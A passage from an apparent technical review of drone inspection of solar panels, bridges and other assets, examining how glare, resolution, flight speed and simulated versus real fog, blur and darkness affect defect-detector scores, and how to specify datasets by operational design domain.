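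Cooling also cannot explain the drop from morning to midday, when the panels received 50% more direct sunlight. Recall for full cell failures fell from 1.00 to zero over those hours in most combinations. Vourkos and colleagues report that the detector missed these failures or classified them as partial. Their labels depend partly on colour, with partial failures appearing orange to bright yellow and full ones deep red. If the camera rescales its colours as the whole scene heats up, a cell can move from one class to the other even though its fault hasn't changed. An operator who only needs to know which cells are faulty could reduce this loss by merging the two classes.

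### Glare and viewing angle

Dust shows the effect of glare more clearly, because it needs no heat. The mirror geometry from the section on image changes predicts where the trouble should be. At 13:30, the panels reflected the sun southwards and upwards at about 54° to the horizontal. A drone south of the panels, looking north with its camera 54° below the horizontal, would have had the reflection in the centre of the frame. At 8 m, midday recall fits this well:

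| Camera angle below the horizontal | Distance from the reflection | Midday recall for dust, 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 44° | 0.95 |
| 30° | 24° | 0.96 |
| 45° | 9° | 0.17 |
| 60° | 6° | 0.72 |
| 90° | 36° | 0.97 |

But the angle of the reflection doesn't depend on height, and at 45° the detector found 96% of dusty panels from 4 m and 90% from 12 m. Glare probably contributed to the 0.17, but something else about that flight must have made it so bad.

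Vourkos and colleagues recommend keeping the sun behind the drone when looking for dust. They say a 45° turn to one side did this in the morning. Their scores only partly support the advice. In the morning, that turn gave a recall of 0.93 and the opposite turn gave 1.00. In the afternoon, the two turns gave 1.00 and 0.75, so direction did matter then.

Glare also affected the thermal detector, but by adding false detections. At midday, with the camera 60° or more below the horizontal, the detector reported reflections of the sun as cell failures. Recall doesn't measure false detections, and the paper reports only that nearly all detections had a precision above 85%.

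### Resolution

The thermal sensor in Cyprus had 160 by 120 pixels and a horizontal field of view of 57°. At a distance d, each pixel therefore covers

2 × d × tan(57° / 2) / 160 ≈ d / 147

or 2.7 cm at 4 m and 8.2 cm at 12 m. The drone saves its thermal images at 640 by 512 pixels, but the enlargement adds no detail. A bird dropping a few centimetres across fills about one real pixel at 4 m.

Tilting the camera has much the same effect as climbing, because it lengthens the line of sight. For a roughly level target, the distance along the camera's axis is the height divided by the sine of the angle below the horizontal. Sorted by that distance, the morning results for bird droppings fall into a fairly neat order:

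| Height and camera angle | Distance along the axis | Morning recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m, 30° | 4.0 m | 0.79 |
| 4 m, 90° | 4.0 m | 0.79 |
| 4 m, 60° | 4.6 m | 0.69 |
| 4 m, 45° | 5.7 m | 0.41 |
| 8 m, 90° | 8.0 m | 0.38 |
| 4 m, 30° | 8.0 m | 0.10 |
| 8 m, 30° | 16.0 m | 0.03 |

The recall of 0.77 from the nearly horizontal flight at 2 m doesn't fit because the calculation treats the tilted panels as level. Vourkos and colleagues call 60° the best angle for droppings at 4 m, but the camera pointing straight down did better in the morning.

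Larger or hotter targets are less sensitive to distance. In the morning, with the camera at 30°, recall for partial cell failures was 0.85 at both 8 m and 12 m. Vourkos and colleagues cite a hotspot detector, RGR-Net, whose average precision was 0.898 at 28 m and 0.806 at 60 m but did not fall steadily in between. A survey height chosen for detecting failed cells can therefore be useless for detecting small droppings.

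### What flight speed did

Vourkos and colleagues list nine earlier solar studies, only three of which give a flight speed. Their own test compared three speeds, all at 4 m and 30°.

| Speed | Partial cell failures, from morning to late afternoon | Bird droppings, from morning to late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.92, 0.62, 0.85, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.00, 0.33, 0.18 |
| 1.8 m/s | 0.92, 0.50, 0.35, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.56, 0.00 |
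| 2.6 m/s | 1.00, 0.50, 0.31, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.51, 0.00 |

The paper attributes missed droppings to motion blur at higher speeds, but the scores did not fall consistently as speed increased. Recall fell in the morning and late afternoon but rose in the afternoon. Over the four hours combined, the detector found about 24, 22 and 20 of 156 droppings at the three speeds, a difference that chance could easily produce.

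Blur should have been slight anyway. Uncooled thermal sensors like this one typically take around 10 ms to respond, and a drone flying at 2.6 m/s moves 2.6 cm in that time. That is about one real pixel at a distance of 4 m and half a pixel at 8 m.

For partial cell failures, the paper highlights the perfect morning score at the highest speed and suggests that shorter exposure of each frame kept the image from saturating. It gives less attention to the afternoon, when recall fell from 0.85 to 0.31 as speed rose. Neither result was checked with a repeat flight, so the experiment can't show whether speed helped or harmed detection.

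### How far to trust the Cyprus scores

Recall cannot exceed 1, but the table gives 1.08 for partial cell failures at midday, from 4 m with the camera at 45°, or 28 found out of 26. This suggests that Vourkos and colleagues compared the number of detections with the number of known defects instead of matching each detection to a defect. The extra detections could include the three full failures mislabelled as partial, reflections, or real defects that the handheld inspection missed, since the paper notes that some defects were easier to see in the drone's images.

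When scores are based on counts, a false detection can offset a miss, so the other midday scores may also be too high. This error is very unlikely to explain the zeros in all 21 late-afternoon flights.

Of the 60 panels, 57 were dusty, so a detector that called every panel dusty would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 95%. Every panel also had a hot junction box. High scores for these two categories are therefore weak evidence that the detector can recognise a clean, healthy panel, though the sharp drops in score are still informative.

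Only three cells had failed fully, and finding all three is compatible with a true recall as low as about 30% (95% confidence interval). The team flew at one site during a single week of similar weather, and flew each combination only once at each hour. The thermal training images included panels at the same 25° tilt in summer, so the detector may have been trained on images of this station. Results could be quite different at a new site in March.

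Lysyi and colleagues, whose palette-tolerant solar detector came up earlier, also relied on counts to check their system. On 20 panels in Ukraine, it reported 88 defects and technicians found 90. The team reports a recall of 96%, but they compared total counts for each panel rather than matching individual defects, so a miss and a false alarm on the same panel cancel out. The system undercounted on only one panel, where it reported two defects instead of five.

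### Bridges photographed by inspectors and by drones

Real flights vary in more than weather and time of day. In *Dataset review of exposed reinforcement in concrete bridges*, Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen (2026) trained detectors to find exposed reinforcement, steel bars that show where the concrete over them has broken away. They trained the detectors on photographs that inspectors had taken by conventional means over several decades, then tested them on three public collections and on 250 drone images of 18 canal bridges, taken on six days in 2025.

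They scored the detectors by F2, which combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

| Test images | Best F2 | Mean share of the image covered by a target |
|---|---|---|
| Dacl10k, mostly conventional photographs | 0.584 | 4.2% |
| UBID-ER-val, the new drone images | 0.505 | 0.13% |
| CODEBRIM, mostly close views | 0.430 | 2.8% |
| S2DS, small patches cut from larger photographs | 0.229 | 2.2% |

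Drone images were not the hardest set, so these scores don't show that flying always makes detection worse. The collections also differ in how people drew the boxes and took the photographs. In S2DS, for example, the boxes fit tightly around the bars, whereas many training boxes include the broken concrete. A prediction can therefore cover the right damage and still have too low an IoU.

Still, the best detector missed about half the labelled damage in the drone images (recall 0.498). Targets filled a ninth as much of the image as they did in the training photographs, and many were in the background or at an angle. Images taken from under the decks were also often overexposed because the surroundings were bright. Lack of sharpness seems a less likely cause, because the drone images were sharper on average than the training set by the team's measure.

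The detector's scores depended heavily on the size at which it processed each image. F2 was 0.505 when the software reduced each drone image from 5,280 to 4,000 pixels across, but at best 0.376 when it used the same size as in training. Cutting the image into tiles raised recall to 0.664 and lowered precision to 0.227. For every 100 damaged places, the detector would then find about 66 instead of 50, but produce roughly 226 false alarms instead of 43. Bartczak and colleagues chose the best settings on the same images they used for scoring, so scores on new bridges would probably be lower.

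An earlier study by the same team, *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion* (2025), followed one inspection from flight to repair list. Its detector had an F1 of 0.70 on 43 images from CODEBRIM and a recall of 0.422 on 18 images from the drone. These are different measures on very small sets, so the two scores can't be compared precisely. Tiling lowered recall to 0.375, whereas it raised recall in the later study, so operators have to test settings like this on images from their own flights.

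### Turbine blades and multispectral surveys

Field tests of turbine blades have covered a wide range of weather without measuring its effect on defect recall. The 120 flights by Shi and colleagues, described earlier for their exposure control, took place at five wind farms, in temperatures from 5 to 33 °C and winds of up to 12 m/s. Sudden light rain occasionally interrupted the work. The flights show that a drone can photograph blades in those winds.

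Repeated flights over ground targets have measured reflectance, the share of light that a surface reflects, rather than defects. *Real-time Reflectance Generation for UAV Multispectral Imagery using an Onboard Downwelling Spectrometer* (2024) flew a drone 26 times between sunrise and sunset on a clear day in May. It used only the 15 flights between 08:30 and 15:30, because the light sensor had problems when the sun was lower than 40°. Two of these were then dropped because a reference panel was overexposed, which left 13 usable flights despite the clear sky.

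The power-line tower test by Riss and colleagues used images from a different day, but it didn't compare flights at different hours or speeds over the same insulators. Crews looking for cracked insulators therefore have no equivalent of the Cyprus table to plan from.

### Flight windows for thermal surveys

Operators deal with many of these problems by restricting when they fly. For solar plants, the usual reference is the International Electrotechnical Commission's technical specification TS 62446-3 (IEC, 2017), which covers the equipment, ambient conditions, procedure and report for outdoor thermal inspection. Spataru summarises its main limits as irradiance above 600 W/m², wind below 28 km/h, little cloud and at most 3 cm per pixel.

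Wind carries heat away from the panel, which can make a fault look less severe or hide it, according to Commercial UAV News. The wind limit is therefore mainly there to keep the measurement accurate, rather than to protect the drone. Shi and colleagues flew in winds of up to 43 km/h, which may be acceptable for visible-light photographs of a blade but would exceed the limit for a thermal solar survey. Moving clouds also disturb the temperature pattern, because panels that have just been in shade are cooler than their neighbours.

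Under a looser rule, panels should run at 30% or more of their rated output. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports this limit from an inspection by Dronetech, and Commercial UAV News also mentions it. Manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 W/m², and output is roughly proportional to irradiance, so 30% corresponds to around 300 W/m². The Danish evidence suggests that shorted diodes and heavy dirt would still show at that level, but cracked cells and broken connections would not. A report from such a flight should list the faults the flight could have detected, because otherwise the owner may assume that panels with no reported cracks have none.

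iDNES.cz also gives a detection success rate of 99.6% for the software used on that inspection. It calls the system certified, but doesn't say which images or weather the test included, or whether the figure is recall. It is best treated as the operator's own claim.

Waiting for strong sun delays inspections by hours and sometimes whole seasons. Teodoro (2025) flew only on clear days, at times chosen to keep irradiance above 600 W/m². Spataru notes that the limits restrict thermal inspection in some places. A wrong forecast means a wasted journey, which is obvious to the crew at the time. A flight in weak light is a less obvious failure, because it can produce a complete set of images in which the faults are too cool to see.

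### The price of finer pixels and more overlap

The specification's resolution rule gives about five pixels along each side of a solar cell. Sitemark, a company that analyses solar inspections, normally flies at 35 m with 5 cm pixels, which gives about three. It says that flying at 23 m to get 3 cm pixels takes 2.5 times as long and more than doubles the cost of collecting the images. These are the company's own figures, but the geometry makes them plausible. At 23 m each pass covers a strip two thirds as wide, so the drone needs 1.5 times as many passes, and it may also have to fly more slowly to keep the same overlap between consecutive images.

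Overlap has a similar cost. If each image overlaps the next by a share f along the route and neighbouring passes overlap by s, the average point appears in

1 / ((1 − f) × (1 − s))

images. The bridge-crack workflow of Li and colleagues uses 70% and 50%, so each point appears in about seven images. With 80% in both directions, the number is 25. Raising the overlap between passes from 50% to 80% alone means 2.5 times as many passes over a large site.

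The extra views help most against glare. iDNES.cz reports that Dronetech uses 80% overlap because it makes reflections of the sun, the drone or passing birds easy to eliminate. When people reviewed every photograph, crews preferred less overlap because each extra image added work. Automatic review removes much of that work, but it can report the same fault several times. Lysyi and colleagues merge detections that lie within about 1 m of each other on the ground. On one test set, this reduced the share of false positives caused by duplicates from 22% to 7%.

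The route matters too, because more images from a bad angle would not help. According to *Visual Localization via Semantic Structures in Autonomous Photovoltaic Power Plant Inspection* (2025), a drone over a solar plant has to avoid reflections from the panels and minimize interference from its own shadow. For the Cyprus panels at 13:30, that would have meant keeping a north-facing camera well away from 54° below the horizontal.

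### Short exposures and slow flight

Bartczak and colleagues inspected a bridge near Ghent in 2025, flying the drone at 3 m/s in the open with an exposure of about 1/1000 s. In the dimmer light under the deck, they lengthened the exposure to 1/640 s and slowed the drone to 1 m/s. The slower flight more than made up for the longer exposure, reducing the distance travelled during each exposure from 3 mm to 1.6 mm. The 1/640 s setting overexposed parts of the bridge's exterior, but the team had planned a separate flight to photograph them.

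Detecting fine cracks requires much slower flight or much shorter exposures. Li and colleagues kept their drone about 5 m from the bridge, so that each pixel covered 0.1 to 0.2 mm of the surface, and used exposures of around 1/1000 s to limit blur. At that exposure, a drone must fly no faster than 0.1 to 0.2 m/s to keep forward blur within one pixel. Flying at 1 m/s would require an exposure of 1/5,000 to 1/10,000 s, which needs bright light. A recommendation of 1/1000 s is therefore incomplete without a flight speed and pixel size. Li and colleagues' published scores come from SDNET2018, a public set of concrete photographs, so they don't measure how well the detector handled blur on these flights.

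### Rejecting images and flying again

A crew can check for blur before leaving the site. One common measure of sharpness adds up the squared differences in brightness across edges, which blur makes smaller. Relying on a single threshold is risky because the score also depends on how many edges the scene has. When Bartczak and colleagues used a version of this measure to compare their bridge collections, CODEBRIM had the lowest mean sharpness, 6.9 on a scale of 100, although the team describes its damage photographs as very high in quality. Many of those photographs have plain backgrounds with few edges. The drone images scored 26.9, perhaps partly because old concrete and spider webs add many edges.

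A fixed sharpness threshold could reject a good photograph of smooth concrete and pass a blurred one of a cluttered girder. Comparing overlapping images of the same surface is fairer. The crew can also calculate the blur length from the flight log. This calculation doesn't depend on what is in the image, but it won't reveal bad focus or a wet lens.

Rejected images leave gaps that someone has to fill. Lysyi and colleagues automate a second look during the flight. When their detector finds something small with low confidence, the software calculates the direction from the drone to that spot, turns the camera to centre it and takes another image. The detector then confirms or rejects its first finding. In their test, this raised recall for small targets from 0.84 to 0.86. The test set was a fixed collection of panel images, so the second look must have been simulated, and the gain on a real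 flight could be larger or smaller.

Such a system returns only to places where the detector has made a low-confidence detection. If blur or glare has erased the fault from the first image, there is no detection to trigger a second. The system therefore has to check image quality separately, on every frame, including those with no detections.

A repeat flight can take little time compared with the rest of an inspection. On the bridge near Ghent, the pass under the deck took 19 minutes and produced 1,282 images. The detector drew 16,822 boxes on them, which the software reduced to 1,813 candidates, and people then spent 4.25 hours narrowing these down to 66 confirmed defects. Repeating the pass that day would have added only another 19 minutes of flying, while returning the following week would have required another journey and, for a thermal survey, another wait for sun and light wind.

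## Whether gains on simulated conditions hold in real ones

A crew may wait months for the fog or snow its model must handle, so developers simulate these conditions. Most of the gains reported so far come from simulated images. The debate over whether such gains hold in real conditions began with photographs of everyday objects, because researchers had hundreds of trained networks to compare there. Tests on drone images came later and are still few.

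### Effective robustness

A network can do better on difficult images simply because it does better on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, set out to separate the two effects. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as the corruptions of ImageNet-C. Others were natural, meaning that they used unmodified photographs from new sources. The paper's main measure is effective robustness:

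ρ = accuracy under the shift − β(accuracy on the standard test)

The function β gives the accuracy that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would have under the shift. Taori and colleagues found β by fitting a line to the scores of 78 networks with no special training for robustness.

Suppose a crack classifier is right on 80% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones. After training on artificial fog, it is right on 84% of clear images and 67% of foggy ones. If ordinary classifiers that score 84% on clear images usually score 65% in fog, its effective robustness is 67 − 65 = 2 points. The other five points of its seven-point gain in fog came from being a better classifier in general.

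A crew working in fog benefits from all seven points. Taori and colleagues call this total gain relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both it and effective robustness (ρ), because ρ can rise while the model gets worse. Adversarial training, which uses tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors, is an example. On one set of video frames, networks trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training.

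Most methods gave little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. Performance on artificial corruptions was also a poor guide to performance on natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, was only 0.24. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but the benefit was small and uneven. One network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same images did slightly worse than expected.

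Taori and colleagues add that an average over many corruptions could hide one that does predict real performance. Brightness and Gaussian blur tracked some natural shifts better than the other corruptions did, but training on brightness changes or blur produced little effective robustness on those shifts.

### Real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found a case where augmentation did help. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet object names with the word "blurry", and compared errors on these images with errors on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs.

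| ResNet-50 classifier | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65% | 58.7% |
| Ten times more labelled images | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |

AugMix applies combinations of simple alterations, such as shifts and colour changes, and blends the results. DeepAugment randomly distorts the internal values of an image-to-image network, then passes each training image through it. Neither method uses the blurs that appear in the test.

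Together, the two methods lowered the error by 20 percentage points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur, so the gain on real blur was about a third as large. The gain doesn't seem to come from better classification in general, since the error on clean photographs from 200 ImageNet classes was 7.9% with ordinary training and 8.0% with both methods.

The simulated test also exaggerated augmentation's advantage over extra data. AugMix beat the larger training set by five points on simulated blur but by only 0.4 points on real blur, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 photographs.

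Basart and colleagues also found shifts that augmentation did not fix. A shopfront classifier trained on street images from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on North American images and 56.7% on French ones. With AugMix, the error rate in France was still 55.4%. French shops look different, and altering the pixels of North American images does not teach the network what French shops look like.

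### Similarity between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offered an explanation for such mixed results. They trained classifiers on small photographs with different alterations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images contained. Geometric alterations helped, but colour changes did not. They attributed this to the training software, which sometimes overlaid shifted copies of an image, producing an effect much like motion blur.

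To measure the resemblance, they passed altered and original images through a network and recorded how each alteration changed its internal features. If f(a) is the average change for one training alteration a, and f(c) the change for a test corruption c, their distance is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

Because the distance is a minimum, only the most similar training alteration counts. Across 512 combinations of nine basic alterations, the rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

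Using the minimum makes sense because a network may need only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on noisy test images stayed low unless almost none of the training images contained noise. Pouladi and colleagues' drone-tracking results fit this pattern, since including some foggy images mattered more than how many were included.

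Mintun and colleagues tested well-known augmentation methods on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark. The methods did significantly worse, although some still beat ordinary training. The new corruptions were also simulated, so these tests measure how well gains carry over from one simulation to another and are only indirect evidence of what happens in real weather.

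The three studies are compatible, because most of the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues tested have little to do with weather or blur. They include newly collected photographs of the same classes, objects in unusual settings, neighbouring video frames, and images selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. There is no obvious reason why training on artificial fog would help with any of these. The Flickr photographs are closer to what the networks trained on, and part of the gain carried over to them.

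For inspection, this suggests that training on artificial fog should help in real fog to the extent that the two look alike, but probably won't help with an unfamiliar make of insulator. A real flight in fog often involves unfamiliar insulators too.

A simulated condition has to match the real one in more than visibility. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested detectors that look for missing people in drone images, using artificial smoke and dust. At the highest severity, the smoke let through about 25% of the light and the dust about 24%, and both left almost the same contrast in the image. Yet one detector, YOLOv11, found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. The simulated dust is brown instead of grey, has a different pattern of thick and thin patches, and includes coarse grain. The experiment doesn't isolate which of these differences mattered, but a developer who matched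 only visibility could easily simulate the wrong haze.

### Real haze seen from a drone

The most direct aerial test, *HazyDet*, concerns vehicles, not inspected assets. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added artificial haze to 11,000 clear drone images and photographed another 600 scenes in real fog over towns, countryside and coast. People labelled the cars, trucks and buses with the help of software. None of the detectors in the experiments below were trained on the real foggy images.

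Feng and colleagues made the haze with the scattering formula, using distances estimated by a neural network. They asked 280 people to help choose the distance estimator whose haze looked most realistic. The fog density β averaged 0.045 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. If the distances are in metres, the average corresponds to a visibility of about 87 m, and the range to 24 to 196 m. This is very thick haze for a drone flight, so it may be denser than the real fog in which the team could fly.

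The table shows the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector. In three rows, the test images were also processed with dehazing software before detection.

| Training and processing | Artificial haze | Real haze |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| Clear images, dark channel prior | 44.0 | 20.6 |
| Clear images, C2PNet | 42.9 | 22.4 |
| Clear images, RIDCP | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| Artificial haze | 48.7 | 23.6 |

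Training on artificial haze raised mAP by 9.2 points in artificial haze and by 2.1 points in real haze. A developer who tested only on simulated images would have expected more than four times the actual gain in real haze.

Dehazing with the dark channel prior, which treats any patch without dark pixels as foggy, raised scores by 4.5 points in artificial haze but lowered them by 0.9 in real haze. Scores reported on artificial fog for insulator detectors that include a filter based on the same prior may therefore not hold in real fog.

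RIDCP, a newer dehazing network, did best in real haze, but its 0.6-point lead over training on artificial haze is too small to rank the two. Restoration was at least competitive here, whereas it came last in the road test by Gupta and colleagues. Image quality was again a poor predictor of detector performance. C2PNet produced the images closest to the clear originals, with a PSNR of 21.3 dB against 16.2 dB for RIDCP, but helped the detector less in both kinds of haze.

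### What else changed in the real images

Fog probably doesn't cause all of the drop from 48.7 to 23.6, although the drop looks like a result of using artificial haze. The scores of TOOD, another detector trained on artificial haze, differ greatly by vehicle type.

| Test images | Cars | Trucks | Buses | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial haze | 58.4 | 33.6 | 62.2 | 51.4 |
| Real haze | 48.3 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 25.8 |

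At the same distance, fog should hide a small car at least as well as a bus, so the much larger losses for trucks and buses point to another cause, such as unfamiliar truck models or confusion between the classes. Trucks and buses are less than 6% of the labelled vehicles in the real images, but they carry two thirds of the weight in the mAP. The score for cars fell by only 17%. An inspection team could see the same effect if a rare defect looked different at a new site, and training on more fog would not fix it.

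Artificial haze predicted the ranking of detectors better than it predicted their scores. For the ten single-stage detectors that Feng and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between mAP in artificial and real haze works out to 0.88. The main exception was YOLOX, which ranked eighth in artificial haze and fifth in real haze. Taori and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a detector that is better in general would rank higher in both sets. Testing whether this explains the correlation would require scores on clear images of the places photographed in fog.

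*A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) pairs hazy aerial and ground views with haze-free ones and includes on-site measurements of haze density. According to Feng and colleagues, the dataset has only 359 images and relies on artificial smoke. Because the smoke is physically in front of the camera, the sensor and its automatic exposure respond as they would in the field, though smoke may scatter light differently from fog.

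### Adapting to a few real foggy images

Feng and colleagues also changed the network. Their detector, DeCoDet, estimates the distance to each part of the scene and adjusts its filters accordingly, since distant objects look smaller and foggier. These additions raised the detector's mAP by a small amount, 1.5 points, in both artificial haze (from 45.9 to 47.4) and real haze (from 22.8 to 24.3). The gain may have been the same because distance affects the size of a vehicle in real images just as it does in simulated ones.

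A later version of the paper divides the real images into 400 for training and 200 for testing. Training then takes two steps:

1. The detector learns from artificial haze, with only the first part of the network fixed.
2. It continues on the 400 real images at a lower learning rate, with the early and middle parts fixed.

Freezing most of the network limits how closely it can fit the small real collection, which reduces the risk that it memorises those scenes. Feng and colleagues report that their method beat the next best by 1.5 points on the real test images. Because the method uses both the depth-based design and the two-step training, this result doesn't show how much the 400 images contributed.

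Using several video frames may also help when a single frame is not enough. Pouladi and colleagues describe an experiment by van Lier and others on small objects in real bad weather, in which detection in poor visibility improved when the detector used successive frames, and also when the training data was designed with haze in mind. An inspection drone already records overlapping frames, so using them would need no extra flying, but a crack that is faint in every frame is harder to detect than a moving object.

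### Darkness

The evidence for night flights is weaker and less encouraging. Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated low light as well as smoke and dust. To simulate low light, they reduced the photon count, added a blue tint and sensor noise, and saved the result as an ordinary image. The three severity levels kept 33%, 13% and 4.5% of the light. At 4.5%, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR detected none of the 1,097 people in SARD, a collection of staged rescue scenes.

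At least some of this evidence was still in the images, but the detectors had not learned to use it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained the detectors with images at the two milder light levels and tested them at the third, most severe level. Recall rose from zero to 0.19 for YOLOv11, 0.12 for Faster R-CNN and 0.06 for RT-DETR.

They then ran YOLOv11 on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or night, from the public VisDrone collection. The model found 2 of 759 people before the low-light training and 4 afterwards. Even allowing for chance, the second result implies a recall below about 1.3%. The training's gain of 19 points in simulated darkness almost disappeared on the real images.

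This test can't show that the simulated darkness caused the failure. The detector was trained on images of people in open country, while VisDrone shows pedestrians in lit city streets at a different scale. The detector might have missed most of them in daylight too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge this and propose repeating the test on daytime images of similar scenes. If recall there were 0.60, darkness would explain most of the failure, but if it were 0.02, we could learn almost nothing about darkness from the test.

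The simulation also dims the whole frame evenly, whereas street lamps on a real night leave some areas bright and others in deep shadow. It leaves out the longer exposure or higher gain that a real camera would use.

The low-light training also had side effects. Over 24 other artificial conditions, it raised Faster R-CNN's average recall by 3.7 points but lowered YOLOv11's by 1.9 and RT-DETR's by 4.3. RT-DETR also lost 3 points on clean images. An operator could end up with a model that does worse in other conditions and no better at night.

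### Rain, snow and camera motion

Artificial rain and snow have not had an equally direct aerial test. Lenhard and colleagues tested their rendered weather on real drone-detection images, but hardly any of those showed falling rain or snow. The closest evidence comes from road driving, where cameras look along the ground and most objects are larger. In that setting, Gurbindo and colleagues found that training on generated bad weather slightly helped one of two detectors in real rain and snow and slightly harmed the other.

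The Flickr photographs are the most relevant real test of motion blur here, but they mix camera movement with poor focus. The test also measures whether a network can name the main object, which may remain recognisable after a blur that removes every hairline crack. Kiran and colleagues improved crop segmentation by 0.162 mIoU at severity 3. If that gain shrank on real blur by the same proportion as the gain on the Flickr images, it would be about 0.06. This is only an illustration, because the two gains need not shrink by the same proportion.

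Inspection research has a similar gap. Neither Liu and Huang nor Kariri and Elleithy compared insulator detectors trained with and without fog on a test set of only real foggy photographs. Until someone does, the HazyDet result is the best available estimate of how much to discount gains from fog training, though it comes from vehicles seen at much longer range, so applying it to insulators is an inference.

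### Large pretrained models

Since the ImageNet dispute, developers have increasingly started from foundation models instead of training a network from scratch. Foundation models were trained on far more images than most of the networks in that dispute, so they are good candidates for showing the benefit of diverse data that Taori and colleagues reported.

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested foundation models for Earth observation on six tasks with twelve artificial corruptions of image appearance and geometry. Existing models performed significantly worse on the corrupted images, despite their scale and varied pretraining. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, declined less, particularly on tasks that involve both.

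The choice of model also depends on the disturbance. Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, compared seven foundation-model entries with two conventionally trained networks on five Earth-observation datasets. They simulated faults in the image products, such as lost resolution and an incorrect brightness scale. The models' ranking under lost resolution largely reversed under brightness errors. One model, which takes the image resolution as an extra input, was the most robust to lost resolution and the most sensitive to brightness errors on satellite products.

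If that pattern holds for drone images, the best model for blurred frames could be a poor choice for changing sunlight. But resolution loss only roughly approximates motion blur, and satellite images go through more processing than drone photographs before they reach the model.

*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in text, on images taken by low-flying drones. Bad weather lowered their performance on datasets including HazyDet. The paper suggests that when fog or low light weakens the visual evidence, a model may rely too much on patterns from its language training and describe things that are not there. In an inspection, such a model could report that an insulator is intact because most are. It can also give a convincing written explanation for the error, whereas a detector that fails in fog usually returns no box.

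Small defects are also hard for these models to detect. Their image encoders typically divide a picture into patches of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 pixels, and an object seen from high up may fill less than one patch. A crack one pixel wide that crosses a 14-pixel patch covers about 7% of it, and fog can also reduce its contrast. Using full-resolution tiles would help with size but would not restore lost contrast.

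These results don't show whether scale narrows the gap between simulated and real weather. *REOBench* and *RSPDBench* use artificial degradations, and about 95% of the images in HazyDet have artificial haze. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) is closer to actual drone use, and found that Llama 3.2 Vision performed best among the vision-language models it tested in a degraded environment. But it ran as few as five trials per configuration, and the task was navigation rather than inspection.

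Evidence from real solar stations is more relevant, though indirect. Although Zhu and colleagues built their DD-LIVM system on two foundation models, it was less accurate in settings whose terrain was missing from the training data. Large-scale pretraining evidently did not remove the need for training images from the kind of site where the system would be used.

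## Specifying the conditions, collecting the images and designing the test

A team has to write down where and when the model should work before it can collect images from the right sites in the right weather. Engineers call this list the operational design domain (ODD), a term from self-driving cars. Aviation researchers have since built a method around it for specifying image sets, mainly for cameras that help an aircraft land.

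### From a landing approach to a set of images

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a network that finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), combines images rendered from Google Earth with frames from real landing videos. Six parameters describe the aircraft's position and orientation, and each has a permitted range. For example, the distance to the aiming point on the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles.

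A network's input is pixels rather than distances, so the next step is to project these ranges through the camera's geometry to find where in the frame a runway can appear and how large it can be. The permitted weather needs a similar conversion, and Cappi and colleagues suggest turning it into ranges of brightness and contrast that the images must cover.

They then set four requirements for the dataset:

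- source suitability: rendered images must resemble those the real camera will take
- completeness: the images must cover the operating conditions in the ODD
- representativeness: each parameter must cover its full range, in the specified proportions
- accuracy: the labels must be correct and unambiguous

Google Earth Studio, their image source, could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. An inspection team with no images of wet insulators could likewise declare that, for now, its model works only on dry ones.

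The current version of the dataset is still limited to fair weather. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 images of runways at major airports, rendered by five programs. Two of these are flight simulators that can produce clouds and darkness, but the team left out those conditions to keep images from all five sources comparable. LARD is a good example of how to specify viewing geometry, but it offers no evidence about weather.

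Bougacha and colleagues also tested detectors on "extended" runways, for which some parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 57% of the extended ones, and a detector trained on both kinds found 95%. The second detector had a lower mAP on the ordinary test (0.627 against 0.697) because the scoring counted its correct detections of extended runways as false. With a score that accepts them, it was slightly ahead (0.698 against 0.688). For inspection, this suggests training on images from a little outside each limit, though the experiment varied only the aircraft's position and orientation.

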